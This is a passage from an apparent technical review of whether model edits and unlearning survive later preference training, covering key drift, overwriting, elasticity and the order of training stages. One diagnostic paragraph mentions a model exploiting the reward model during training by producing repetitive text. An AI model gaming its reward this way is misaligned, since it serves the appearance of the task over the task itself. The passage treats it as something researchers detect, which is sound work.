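U2A improved on plain gradient ascent every time, and on UltraFeedback with Llama-3.1 it also beat DPO and PPO. Adding preferred answers in that setting raised the reward further, to 2.4. But the experimenters had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of mostly dispreferred answers, so U2A was partly removing behaviour they had just taught it. The higher reward also came with less natural text, as perplexity (how unpredictable text is to a language model) rose from 3.9 to 9.4 for Llama-3.1 on UltraFeedback.

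Feng and colleagues show that unlearning needn't lower the reward. They ran it instead of DPO, not before it, so their results don't show that an unlearned model is easier to train on preferences. A developer can use the gradient product to estimate how unlearning a particular forget set would affect the reward. For informative virology answers that the reward model scores highly, the product would be positive, and unlearning them would probably lower the reward. For rude or evasive answers, the product would more often be negative. The estimate covers only the reward at the start of the preference stage, not how well the model learns afterwards.

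### Signs to watch during the run

The following signs are inferences from the training objectives and the norm measurements, and none of the studies above tests them as diagnostics. They are most informative when compared with a control run that starts from the pre-edit model and uses the same data, settings and random seed.

If the reward starts lower than in the control but then rises at the same rate, the edit has lowered the model's starting point but probably done little other harm. A reward that stays flat under GRPO suggests that all the answers in each group are equally bad, as in the EtCon run on a model that AlphaEdit had badly damaged. More training won't help in that case, so the developer should repair or redo the edit. The DPO loss is less useful at the beginning because it starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69, for any model that serves as its own reference, however damaged that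 model is.

A different starting loss indicates a fault in the set-up, most likely that the pre-edit model is serving as the reference. The same mistake shows up in the KL divergence from the reference, which should be zero before the first step, apart from small numerical differences. If the divergence starts at zero but rises much faster than in the control, an enlarged layer may be amplifying each step, and a lower learning rate is the first thing to try. If both the KL divergence and the reward barely move, the model is hardly learning, either because the rewards don't differ or because the steps are too small.

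Developers should record each layer's gradient norm before any clipping. Clipping scales down the whole gradient when its total norm exceeds a limit, so a large gradient in one edited layer can weaken the training of all the others. If that layer's gradient has norm 10, the rest of the network's has norm 1 and the limit is 1, clipping reduces the rest to about 0.1. A spike that appears only in the edited layers, and not in the control, suggests that the edit caused it. A spike across all layers more likely comes from the learning rate or an unusual batch. Comparing the norms of the edited matrices with their pre-edit values takes seconds and can reveal a potential problem before training starts.

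Fluency should be checked on sampled answers, because a reward model may fail to penalise repetition or even score it higher. Gupta and colleagues use generation entropy, which measures the variety of two-word and three-word sequences in the model's text and falls when the model repeats itself. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, generation entropy was 373 with MEMIT, 466 with AlphaEdit and 524 with ENCORE. If entropy is already low before the preference stage, the edit caused the problem. If it starts at the control's level and falls during training, the model may be exploiting the reward, and a stronger KL penalty may help. Random text also has high entropy, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

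## Why a localised edit survives or fails: the proposed mechanisms

A localised edit changes a few weight matrices, but later training can change those matrices and the rest of the model. Researchers have proposed several reasons why some edits survive this training and others don't. Most of their evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, but a few studies have compared models' internals before and after DPO, and these show what kind of change an edit would have to survive.

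### Where DPO changes a model

These studies used DPO to make models less toxic and looked mainly at the MLP layers. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons. If $k_i$ is the $i$-th entry of the key and $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$, then

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,k = \sum_i k_i\, w_i .$$

Each $k_i$ is the activation of one neuron, and it determines how much of the column $w_i$ the layer adds to the hidden state.

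Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for columns that promote toxic words in GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters. They trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then picked out the columns closest in direction to the probe. Subtracting one of these columns from the last hidden state made the model's text less toxic. They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

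After DPO, the toxic columns were still there, but the neurons that control them activated less. All the model's weights, including those columns, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values. Many small changes in earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in the hidden state, which kept it away from the region that used to activate those neurons.

Much of the shift came from neurons that were nearly inactive on the toxic prompts. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative value, so a change in its column moves the hidden state in the opposite direction. Each contribution is tiny, but thousands can add up. Inspecting only the most active neurons would miss a large part of DPO's effect.

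In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of DPO's effect on toxicity the toxic neurons explain. In the original model, they set the 256 neurons whose columns were closest to a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO, and changed nothing else. The first column of figures below shows the resulting drop in toxicity as a share of the drop that DPO achieves.

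| Model | 256 toxic neurons | Four larger groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |

The last column comes from the toxicity scores that Yang and colleagues report for a much larger set of neurons. They sorted neurons by whether each neuron's column points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO, then kept those whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO, which were 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons. Because these neurons were selected using the outcome, it isn't surprising that copying their activations reproduces most of the effect. It is more informative that the obviously toxic neurons explain so little, especially in the newer models.

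Preference training looks sparse at the level of single weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, in ten models and found that training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters. But nearly every matrix received a similar share of the changes, and the updates were almost full-rank, meaning they affected nearly all the directions in which a matrix can act. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings, because changing a fifth of the entries in a matrix can slightly alter the activation of almost every neuron.

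An edit could therefore fail as the toxic columns did, with its weights almost unchanged but its key altered. However, the toxicity pairs rewarded the model for avoiding those columns, whereas nothing in an ordinary set of helpfulness pairs rewards it for avoiding "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle.

### A toy memory

A small calculation makes the proposed explanations easier to compare. Suppose that a single layer holds the Space Needle edit and that every key is a vector of length 1. The rest of the network favours "Seattle" over "Paris" by 2 in log-probability, and the edit adds 5 for its own key $k_*$. For any other key $k$, the edit adds 5 times the cosine of the angle between the two keys:

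$$\text{edit margin} = -2 + 5\,(k_*\!\cdot k).$$

Right after the edit, the margin is 3, which makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Seattle".

Later training might leave this layer frozen but change the layers before it, so that the Space Needle produces a different key. If the key turns by 60 degrees, the edit adds only 2.5 and the margin falls to 0.5. The margin changes sign at 66 degrees. At 70 degrees it is about −0.3, and the model gives the old answer even though the edited weights have not changed.

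Suppose instead that the key stays the same and training changes the edited layer. One step of gradient descent on an example with key $k_j$ adds $-\eta\, g_j k_j^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If $u$ is the output direction that favours "Paris" over "Seattle", the step changes the edit margin by

$$-\eta\,(u\cdot g_j)\,(k_j\cdot k_*).$$

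The factor $\eta\,(u\cdot g_j)$ measures how strongly the example pushes against the new answer, and $k_j\cdot k_*$ is the overlap between its key and the edit's key. If the pushes add up to 20 and every overlap is $c$, the margin is $3-20c$, and the model prefers the old answer once $c$ exceeds 0.15. Two keys with that overlap are 81 degrees apart, so training examples can reverse the edit even when their keys are nearly orthogonal to the edit's key.

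The numbers are invented and the model is highly simplified. It assumes one edited layer, a linear effect on the answer and plain gradient descent, and the rest of the network gives "Seattle" a constant lead of 2. It also uses the plain angle between keys, while ROME weights the keys by $C^{-1}$. In practice, the effects of a drifting key and a changing matrix would combine. A 30-degree turn in the key and an overlap of 0.05 with the turned key would leave a margin of about 1.3.

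### Overwriting the edited weights

The simplest explanation is that later training overwrites the edit. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found evidence for this in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They edited 50 facts one at a time in layer 10, then fine-tuned only a five-layer window, varying its position in the network. The fewest edits survived when the window was centred on layer 10. The model retained facts from pretraining about equally well wherever the window was.

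Wen and Zhang removed any fine-tuning text that shared content words with the edited prompts or the true answers, so the data can't have contradicted the edits directly. This fits the second calculation in the toy memory, where training on other subjects changes the edit margin through shared directions in the keys. Ordinary gradient steps don't discount these directions as ROME does when it writes an edit.

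Overwriting can also make a failed edit succeed. Cheng and colleagues found facts that their edited model got wrong before fine-tuning but right afterwards. One edit was meant to change the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model answered "United States", and after unrelated fine-tuning it answered "English". They suggest that edits made in the same batch had interfered with one another, and that fine-tuning removed some of the interference. This is plausible for MEMIT, which solves for all the edits in a batch as one least-squares problem, so fitting one edit can worsen the fit of another. But "English" is a very common answer, and fine-tuning may instead have made common answers more likely.

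Sparse updates give some reason to expect a preference stage to overwrite less of an edit. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning leaves 70% to 95% of weights unchanged within a small tolerance, while supervised fine-tuning leaves only about 5% to 15% unchanged. In the toy memory, if preference training erased the edit from a random fifth of the matrix's entries and left the rest unchanged, the edit would still add about 4, for a margin of 2.

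Real training can go beyond erasing the edit and push an entry well past its pre-edit value. Because the updates are nearly full-rank, they are unlikely to leave the edit's own direction entirely unchanged. The size of the change in that direction matters more than the number of weights that changed, but neither paper on sparsity measures it for an edited fact.

### Key drift from earlier layers

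If earlier layers change, an intact edit may no longer receive the key for which it was computed. The nearest parallel under DPO comes from work on toxicity, in which Lee and colleagues found that neurons had become less active even though their columns were intact. For edited facts, the best evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. When Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers of Llama-2 and trained only the others, edit success still fell from 96% to 72%. Key drift can explain this loss, but overwriting can't, because the edited weights were frozen. However, Wen and Zhang report that freezing the edited layer protects edits.

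Yang and colleagues found that DPO shifted activations by an average of 0.66% in Llama-3.1-8B and 16.71% in Mistral-7B. If every neuron's activation changed by 17% in a random direction, the key would rotate by about 10 degrees, and the edit in the toy memory would add 4.9 instead of 5. If all the activations shrank by 17%, the edit would add about 4.2, and the margin would still be 2.2. Drift of this size would threaten only edits that were already weak.

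This estimate is probably too optimistic for some edits. Some neurons change much more than the average. A ROME edit's effect on a key depends on the weighting $C^{-1}$, which magnifies differences in directions that ordinary text seldom uses, so a small rotation of a key towards one of those directions can matter more than a large rotation towards a common one. Yang and colleagues also measured the shifts on prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, so the keys of ordinary facts may have moved less or differently.

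In Wen and Zhang's comparison of editing methods, MALMEN's edits survived best in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning (web text, film-review classification and instruction data), while edits by ROME and MEMIT survived worst. ROME did best only after fine-tuning on short factual statements in the same format as the edits. These results are hard to reconcile with key drift as the main cause, which should have made MALMEN's edits more fragile than ROME's. MALMEN edited the last six layers of GPT-2 XL, leaving 42 earlier layers in which fine-tuning could disturb the keys, while ROME edited layer 6, which has only a few layers before it. The methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to rule out key drift, but depth alone doesn't determine whether an edit lasts.

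### Facts spread over many layers

Wen and Zhang propose that edited facts are more fragile than others because an edit changes a few layers and fits a few phrasings. A fact learned in pretraining may have support in many layers, because the model met it in many different sentences. GPT-2 XL recalled all of the unedited facts before editing, about 80% after editing, and still about 80% after fine-tuning. The edited facts survived fine-tuning much less well, even though the model initially gave the edited answers an average probability above 99%, compared with only about 60% for the correct answers to unedited facts.

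A variant of the toy memory shows how spreading support across layers helps. Suppose that later training multiplies each layer's contribution to an answer by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If one layer supplies all 5 units of support, the total has a standard deviation of 2.5. If ten layers supply 0.5 each and their factors are independent, the standard deviation is only about 0.8. But if the factor is the same in every layer, spreading gives no protection. A change early in the network that alters the keys in all ten layers might have roughly this effect.

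Wen and Zhang found that ROME's edits outlasted MEMIT's, even though MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. But they had MEMIT edit ten facts at once and ROME only one, so the larger batch may have cancelled any benefit of spreading the edit. MEMIT's layers are also neighbours that each supply part of the same answer for similar keys, so they are much less independent than distant parts of the network that support the same fact.

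The spread of a fact across layers also helps explain why an edited model can still have access to the old fact. The layers that the method left alone may continue to promote "Seattle", with the edit outweighing them, so the place where a fact is stored may not be the best place to override it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this with causal tracing, the method that motivated ROME, which locates facts by restoring internal states. Once the edited layer was known, the strength of the tracing effect there explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in edit success. The paper measured success right after the edit, so whether tracing could predict which edits last remains open.

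Other ways of locating a fact may be more useful. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up facts about a subject from those that later extract the requested attribute. It edits Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by gradient training, not in closed form. Restricting the edits to the lookup components made the old answers harder to elicit with other prompts. When the edited models were retrained on half of the edited facts, the old answers for the other half either did not return or returned more slowly than in models whose edited components had been chosen by their effect on the output.

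The two papers are compatible, because many layers can produce a new answer in an immediate test but only some may change what the rest of the network receives. Probes in *Mechanistic Unlearning* support this, as the model's internal states reflected the new answer more after edits to the lookup components. Edits chosen by their effect on the output had mostly changed the extraction step, which left the old fact available earlier in the network. The retraining was supervised and targeted, so it is uncertain how much editing the lookup components would help against ordinary DPO.

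### AlphaEdit's unused directions

AlphaEdit writes its changes in directions that keys from ordinary text hardly use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this makes the edits vulnerable, because the fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on those directions. Training can therefore put new information there without increasing the loss, and the edit may be lost.

Their supervised fine-tuning results support this for some models. On Llama-2 with 100 edits from zsRE, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35 percentage points and MEMIT's by 10. On GPT2-XL with 1,000 edits, full fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's success rate from 93% to 25%, while MEMIT's rose from 78% to 81%. But in the same test on GPT-J, AlphaEdit stayed at 99%, which is hard to explain if the unused directions are a general weakness.

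The proposed explanation is also incomplete. A loss that doesn't depend on a direction doesn't protect it, but it gives training no reason to change that direction either. The gradient for the edited matrix is a sum of terms $g_j k_j^{\top}$. If the new keys resemble those in AlphaEdit's Wikipedia sample, then $Pk_j \approx 0$, and so

$$\Big(\sum_j g_j k_j^{\top}\Big)P \approx 0 .$$

Plain gradient descent would hardly alter the edit. This holds for DPO as well, because the preference loss changes only the vectors $g_j$.

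This may not hold, for at least three reasons. The later data may use directions that were rare in the Wikipedia sample, as might happen with an unfamiliar answer format. AdamW scales the update to each weight separately, which can move its steps outside the directions of the training keys. LoRA writes its update as a product $BA$, and $A$ usually starts out random, so part of the update can lie in directions that the gradient itself would not change.

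Key drift may be an even greater danger. Suppose that an edited key of length 1 has a component of only 0.2 in the directions AlphaEdit uses. To add 5 to the margin, the edit must add 25 for each unit of that component. If later training reduces the component to 0.1, the edit adds only 2.5 and the margin falls from 3 to 0.5. The key has turned by just 6 degrees, compared with the 60 degrees needed for the same loss in the original toy memory. The Mistral activation shifts would correspond to about 10 degrees, so DPO might weaken AlphaEdit's edits through key drift alone. Nobody appears to have measured the components that would settle whether it can.

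Cheng and colleagues propose projecting later updates so that they avoid the directions an edit uses. For a single edit, multiplying every update to the edited matrix by $I - k_*k_*^{\top}$ would leave the output for $k_*$ unchanged. This would prevent overwriting, but it wouldn't help if earlier layers produced a different key.

### A pull back towards pretraining

*Elasticity* is the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretraining behaviour when trained further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, derive it by treating a language model as a method of data compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to encode that text. A model of limited size has to share its capacity among datasets, and it compresses them best overall by favouring the largest.

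Let $D_1$ be a large pretraining dataset, $D_2$ a much smaller fine-tuning dataset and $D_3$ some still smaller later data. Write $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for how poorly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$, and $l$ for the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$. Their theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means equal up to constant factors. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, later data worsen the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs in series, in which the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

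However, the theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets together, not one that trains on them in sequence. It also assumes that their probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as a limitation. The theorem applies even less well to edits, because ROME solves for a single fact and doesn't fit a dataset. Many edits survive fine-tuning, even though treating an edit as a dataset with one example would imply that it should vanish almost at once.

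The experiments use supervised fine-tuning. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on text written by the others. In all 27 comparisons, moving to an earlier version gave a lower training loss than moving to a later one. This is consistent with a pull towards the model's earlier state, but the earlier versions may have written more predictable text, which would lower the loss without any such pull.

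In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started out more positive, but they changed faster when training on the negative reviews began, and then the change slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Because the later data directly opposed the earlier training, the experiment resembles a preference stage whose reward conflicts with the edit more than one that uses unrelated helpfulness pairs. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single training examples and argues that those with large gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the target, cause most of the return to earlier behaviour.

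The answers that replace a lost edit are a problem for this explanation. Wen and Zhang used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, then fine-tuned the model on web text. The edit raised the probability of "Apple" to 99%. After two epochs of fine-tuning, the most likely answers were "Intel" at 25%, "Nokia" at 15% and "Google" at 8%. "Microsoft", which had a probability of 26% before the edit, was no longer in the top three. On average over the 50 edits, related words gained most of the lost probability and the original answer stayed unlikely.

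Cheng and colleagues saw both outcomes. Editing changed one answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and fine-tuning then changed it to "London". Editing changed another answer from "India" to "Poland", and fine-tuning changed it back to "India". Elasticity could still account for both outcomes if it meant that the model returns to a general habit, such as naming a well-known technology company, rather than to the particular fact. It would then no longer predict which answer will appear, and would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary overwriting.

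### Overlap with the preference gradient

Preference training could also act along the edit's own direction. The edit weakens if the training gradient points against it and strengthens if the gradient points the same way. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that the gradient of a preference loss and an edit can share a subspace.

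Their method, ProFS, edits a model to make it less toxic. It takes pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, subtracts the hidden state of one from that of the other, and removes the average direction of ordinary text. A singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences, two in GPT-2 medium and ten in the larger models. If $P_{\text{tox}}$ projects onto these directions, the edit is

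$$\hat W_{\text{out}} = (I - P_{\text{tox}})\,W_{\text{out}},$$

which stops the layer from writing anything in them. In GPT-2 medium, ProFS with 500 pairs lowered toxicity from 48% to 27%, and DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered it to 36%. Perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5 with ProFS but hardly at all with DPO.

To compare the edit with DPO, Uppaal and colleagues consider a simplified model in which one matrix $W$ turns a hidden state $x$ into a score $e_y^{\top}Wx$ for each token $y$, with $e_y$ the token's output vector. At the first step of DPO, the gradient is roughly proportional to

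$$-\sum_i \Big(e_{y_i^+}\,x_i^{+\top} - e_{y_i^-}\,x_i^{-\top}\Big),$$

where $+$ marks the preferred text and $-$ the rejected one. The parts that both texts share tend to cancel, and the parts that distinguish them, here the toxic ones, remain. ProFS extracts those directions explicitly, while DPO has to average over many pairs to reduce the noise.

They then computed the first DPO gradient $G$ of real MLP layers and measured how much of it lies in the toxic directions, as $\lVert P_{\text{tox}}G\rVert_F/\lVert G\rVert_F$. With two toxic directions in the 1,024-dimensional space of GPT-2 medium, this ratio would be about 0.04 for a random matrix. The ratio for the DPO gradients was well above that. It was larger in later layers and grew as they increased the number of pairs from 8 to 128.

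This supports the idea for toxicity, where the edit and the preference pairs have the same subject, but it is much weaker evidence for the Space Needle edit. The ratio has no sign, so we can't tell from it whether DPO would strengthen or reverse an edit. It also measures only a layer's output directions, whereas the change a gradient step makes to a factual edit's margin, $-\eta\,u^{\top}Gk_*$, depends on the key as well. Helpfulness pairs that mention many cities might share the output directions of "Paris" and "Seattle", but if their keys are nearly orthogonal to the Space Needle's, the step will barely change the edit margin.

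Uppaal and colleagues measure only the first step, and they don't run DPO on a model edited with ProFS. The overlap can change during training, because the hidden states and the examples with the largest gradients change. Still, only this explanation allows a preference stage to strengthen an edit, as GRPO did in EtCon when its reward favoured the new answers.

### What fine-tuning does to the activations

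Cheng and colleagues tried to find out why edits are fragile by comparing activations in four versions of each model: the original, edited, supervised fine-tuned, and edited then fine-tuned. They used 40 prompts about edited facts and 40 from the fine-tuning tasks. For each prompt and layer, they measured how far each changed model's activation was from the original's. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions of these changes.

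Fine-tuning moved the activations further than editing did at every layer, most clearly in GPT2-XL and Llama-2. Editing mainly affected the edited layers and those after them. The two changes in activations were nearly at right angles. Models that were edited and then fine-tuned ended up close to those that were only fine-tuned, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the larger change overwhelms the smaller one.

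The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Half of the prompts came from the fine-tuning tasks, where fine-tuning is supposed to change the activations and editing is not. When the GPT-J results were split by prompt type, the fine-tuned models were clearly separated from the others on the task prompts but mixed with them on the edit prompts. Averaging over both sets may therefore exaggerate how much fine-tuning changes the activations that matter for an edit.

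A change at right angles to an edit also does not remove the edit by itself. If editing moves an activation by 1 unit in some direction and fine-tuning then moves it by 5 units at right angles, the activation is still 1 unit along in the edit's direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The result therefore suggests that the changes from fine-tuning are mostly unrelated to the edits, and it shows no sign of the systematic reversal we would expect from elasticity. The edits could still disappear if later layers respond differently to the shifted activation, or if the larger change from fine-tuning happens to favour a third answer.

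In a more useful comparison of 20 surviving and 20 erased edits in each model, the surviving edits had caused larger activation changes when they were made. This fits the toy memory, where an edit that adds more can survive more drift or opposition, and it suggests that developers could identify fragile edits before the preference stage. But a large activation change isn't the same as a large edit margin, and making every edit stronger could damage other knowledge or enlarge the edited matrices.

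Cheng and colleagues also report that erased edits had moved the activations in directions slightly closer to those of fine-tuning. However, their text and figure caption are inconsistent about which curves belong to the erased edits, so the reverse could be true. Even if the text is right, it is unclear why this similarity would make an edit fragile, since fine-tuning in the same direction as the edit would normally reinforce it.

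## Choosing the order of the stages and re-applying an edit

If later training can overwrite an edit or shift its key, a simple remedy is to edit last. In the running example, the developer would run DPO on the helpfulness pairs and then edit the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. No later training could weaken the edit, but the edit might damage what the model learned from DPO. The developer could also edit first, run DPO and then apply the edit again. Nobody appears to have compared these procedures using a real preference stage. The available evidence comes from swapping the order of other stages and from re-applying an unlearning update after supervised fine-tuning.

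### Why the order matters

Suppose that the edit is one gradient step of size $a$ on a loss $A$, and the preference stage is one step of size $b$ on a loss $B$. Starting from weights $\theta$, the edit moves the model to $\theta - a\nabla A$. The preference step then uses the gradient of $B$ at this new point, which for a small step is approximately $\nabla B - aH_B\nabla A$. Here $H_B$ is the Hessian of $B$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Editing first therefore leads to

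$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - a\nabla A - b\nabla B + ab\,H_B\nabla A .$$

With the steps in the other order, the last term is $ab\,H_A\nabla B$, so the end points differ by

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA} \approx ab\,\big(H_B\nabla A - H_A\nabla B\big).$$

At this level of approximation, the order makes no difference if neither step changes the other's gradient.

Consider a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$. The edit minimises $A = \tfrac12(x-1)^2$, which is lowest at $x = 1$, and the preference stage minimises $B = \tfrac12(x+y)^2$, which is lowest when $x + y = 0$. Both orders start at $(0, 1)$ with step sizes $a = b = 0.1$. Editing first moves the weights to $(0.1, 1)$, where the gradient of $B$ is $(1.1, 1.1)$, and the preference step then moves them to $(-0.01, 0.89)$. Taking the preference step first moves the weights to $(-0.1, 0.9)$, and the edit then moves them to $(0.01, 0.90)$.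 The first result minus the second is $(-0.02, -0.01)$. The formula gives this difference exactly, because both losses are quadratic.

Each loss ends lower when its own step comes last. The edit's loss is 0.490 if the edit comes last and 0.510 if it comes first, and the preference loss is 0.387 or 0.414. This isn't a general law. To a first approximation, editing first changes the edit's final loss by

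$$ab\,\big(\nabla A^{\top}H_B\nabla A - \nabla A^{\top}H_A\nabla B\big)$$

compared with editing last. The first term is positive if $B$ curves upwards in the direction of the edit, which favours editing last. The other term can have either sign and may outweigh it.

The formula is only a guide for real training, because it ignores higher-order terms, which matter over thousands of preference steps, and because a closed-form edit such as ROME solves for its target instead of taking a small step towards it. The preference loss may also depend on the order, because an earlier edit can change both the reference model and the answers GRPO trains on.

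The effect can be much larger in long runs. The table shows the same example when every stage runs until its own loss reaches zero. Both losses start at 0.5.

| Procedure | Final weights | Edit loss | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, then preference stage | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Preference stage, then edit | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 1.125 |
| Edit, preference stage, edit again | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

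Preference training completely undoes an edit made before it, while an edit made afterwards leaves the preference loss higher than it was before any preference training. Editing both before and after does less damage but still cancels the benefit of the preference stage. The weights $(1, -1)$ would satisfy both losses, and repeating the two stages moves the model towards them. Each further round of preference training and editing cuts the remaining preference loss to a quarter of its value.

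The example exaggerates the conflict because its model has only two weights and both losses depend heavily on one of them. In a model with billions of weights, the weights that affect a single fact should overlap far less with those that affect a set of helpfulness pairs.

### What each procedure protects and risks

Editing before the preference stage keeps the edit from disturbing the preference training. It also lets the preference stage teach the model to use the new fact, as GRPO did in EtCon. However, the preference stage may undo the edit, even if the developer freezes the edited layers. If the fact changes after the preference stage is over, the developer can use this order only by running that stage again.

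Editing after preference optimisation protects the edit from that training, and the method can compute the edit for the keys that the trained model produces. The developer then has to repeat the preference evaluation, because the edit has changed the model. If unlearning comes last, a model that still knows virology may produce virology answers during PPO or GRPO, and the reward may reinforce them. A developer also can't edit last if someone else will train the released weights.

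Re-applying the edit after the preference stage can restore what was lost while keeping any benefit of having the new fact in the model during training. It requires an extra round of evaluation, and the repeated change may be too strong if part of the original edit survived. It also requires control of the final weights. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can re-apply an edit after each job, but it can't do this to a copy that a customer has downloaded.

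### Editing and unlearning in both orders

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* reports the largest experiment on order, covering 417 compositions of editing, unlearning and compression but no preference stage. Most tests edit 50 zsRE facts at a time in Llama-3-8B, with results averaged over ten batches. The unlearning targets are WMDP's biology and computer security questions.

The study compares two orders with two measures. If $s_{ij}$ is the score, from 0 to 1, when intervention $i$ comes before intervention $j$, then for a single setting

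$$\text{order-free error} = 1-\max(s_{ij},s_{ji}), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |s_{ij}-s_{ji}| .$$

The order-free error is one minus the score of the better order. The paper's formula uses the minimum of the two scores, but its text describes the maximum, and its results match the text. When MEMIT edited the model before a pruning method called Wanda removed a quarter of its weights, 70% of the edits succeeded, compared with 95% in the opposite order. The reported error is 0.05, but the formula as printed would give 0.30.

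Each order's score combines the two measures. The next table shows edit success in the better and worse orders when the second intervention is unlearning. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with an added training loss on retained text.

| Unlearning method | Fine-tuning as the editor | LoRA as the editor | MEMIT as the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 48% / 0% |
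| Gradient difference | 99% / 32% | 100% / 44% | 93% / 53% |
| RMU | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 96% |

The measures don't record which order did better, but unlearning first almost certainly did better for gradient ascent and gradient difference, because these methods can damage edits already in the model. Gradient ascent alone left the model unable to predict ordinary Wikipedia text.

When RMU was combined with MEMIT, the order hardly mattered. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 58% in the original model to 29% or 30%, depending on the order. The order may have mattered little because the methods changed different layers, with RMU acting on layer 3 and MEMIT on layers 4 to 8. The researchers tested this by making both methods change the same layers. The order sensitivity of edit success was 0.01 with separate layers and 0.00 with shared ones.

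*Composable Interventions for Language Models* concludes that its results show the value of precise methods rather than separate layers. This fits the derivation above, in which the order matters only if one change affects the other's gradient. RMU's retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values, so the keys for zsRE facts should change very little. A preference stage has no such loss, so in this respect it is closer to gradient difference, which trained the last 16 layers by ordinary gradient steps. But gradient difference also lowers the probabilities of whole texts, so the order may well matter more for it than for DPO.

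For sequences with all three kinds of intervention, the researchers recommend compressing first, then unlearning, and editing last. Their own results give little support for editing last. They ran MEMIT, RMU and Wanda in all six orders on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. I have grouped the results below by whether the edit came first, second or last, with two orders in each average.

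| Position of the edit | Edit success, base model | Edit success, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| Second | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Last | 96.1% | 86.4% |

Editing first gave the best results in both models, although in the base model editing last did slightly better on rephrased questions. The differences may be partly noise. For example, MEMIT scored 89% alone but 94% after the weights were rounded to 8 bits, and there is no obvious reason why rounding would improve an edit.

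The 25-point gap between the two orders of MEMIT and Wanda may also be due to chance. When Wanda removed 35% of the weights instead of 25%, the two orders scored 85% and 86%, and heavier pruning should not make edits survive better. The gap was also close to zero in Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B. A developer would therefore need repeated runs before choosing an order based on a small effect.

MMLU would not have revealed the 25-point gap, since the two orders gave almost the same score on it.

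### The same data at different points in training

A model's training history can also affect later unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) gave models the same training data in different orders and then applied identical unlearning. *Retrain equivalence* means that an unlearned model makes the same predictions as one trained from scratch without the forget set.

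Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four supervised stages. Three stages always came in the same order: general instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors and school maths. The remaining stage taught the models to refuse unsafe requests and came first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a version of NPO without a reference model. Removing the refusal stage leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four versions of a model have the same retraining target.

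The table shows how far one epoch of unlearning lowered the average log-probability of a refusal and 20 rephrasings of it in Llama-3.1-8B. A larger number means more forgetting.

| When the model learned to refuse | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

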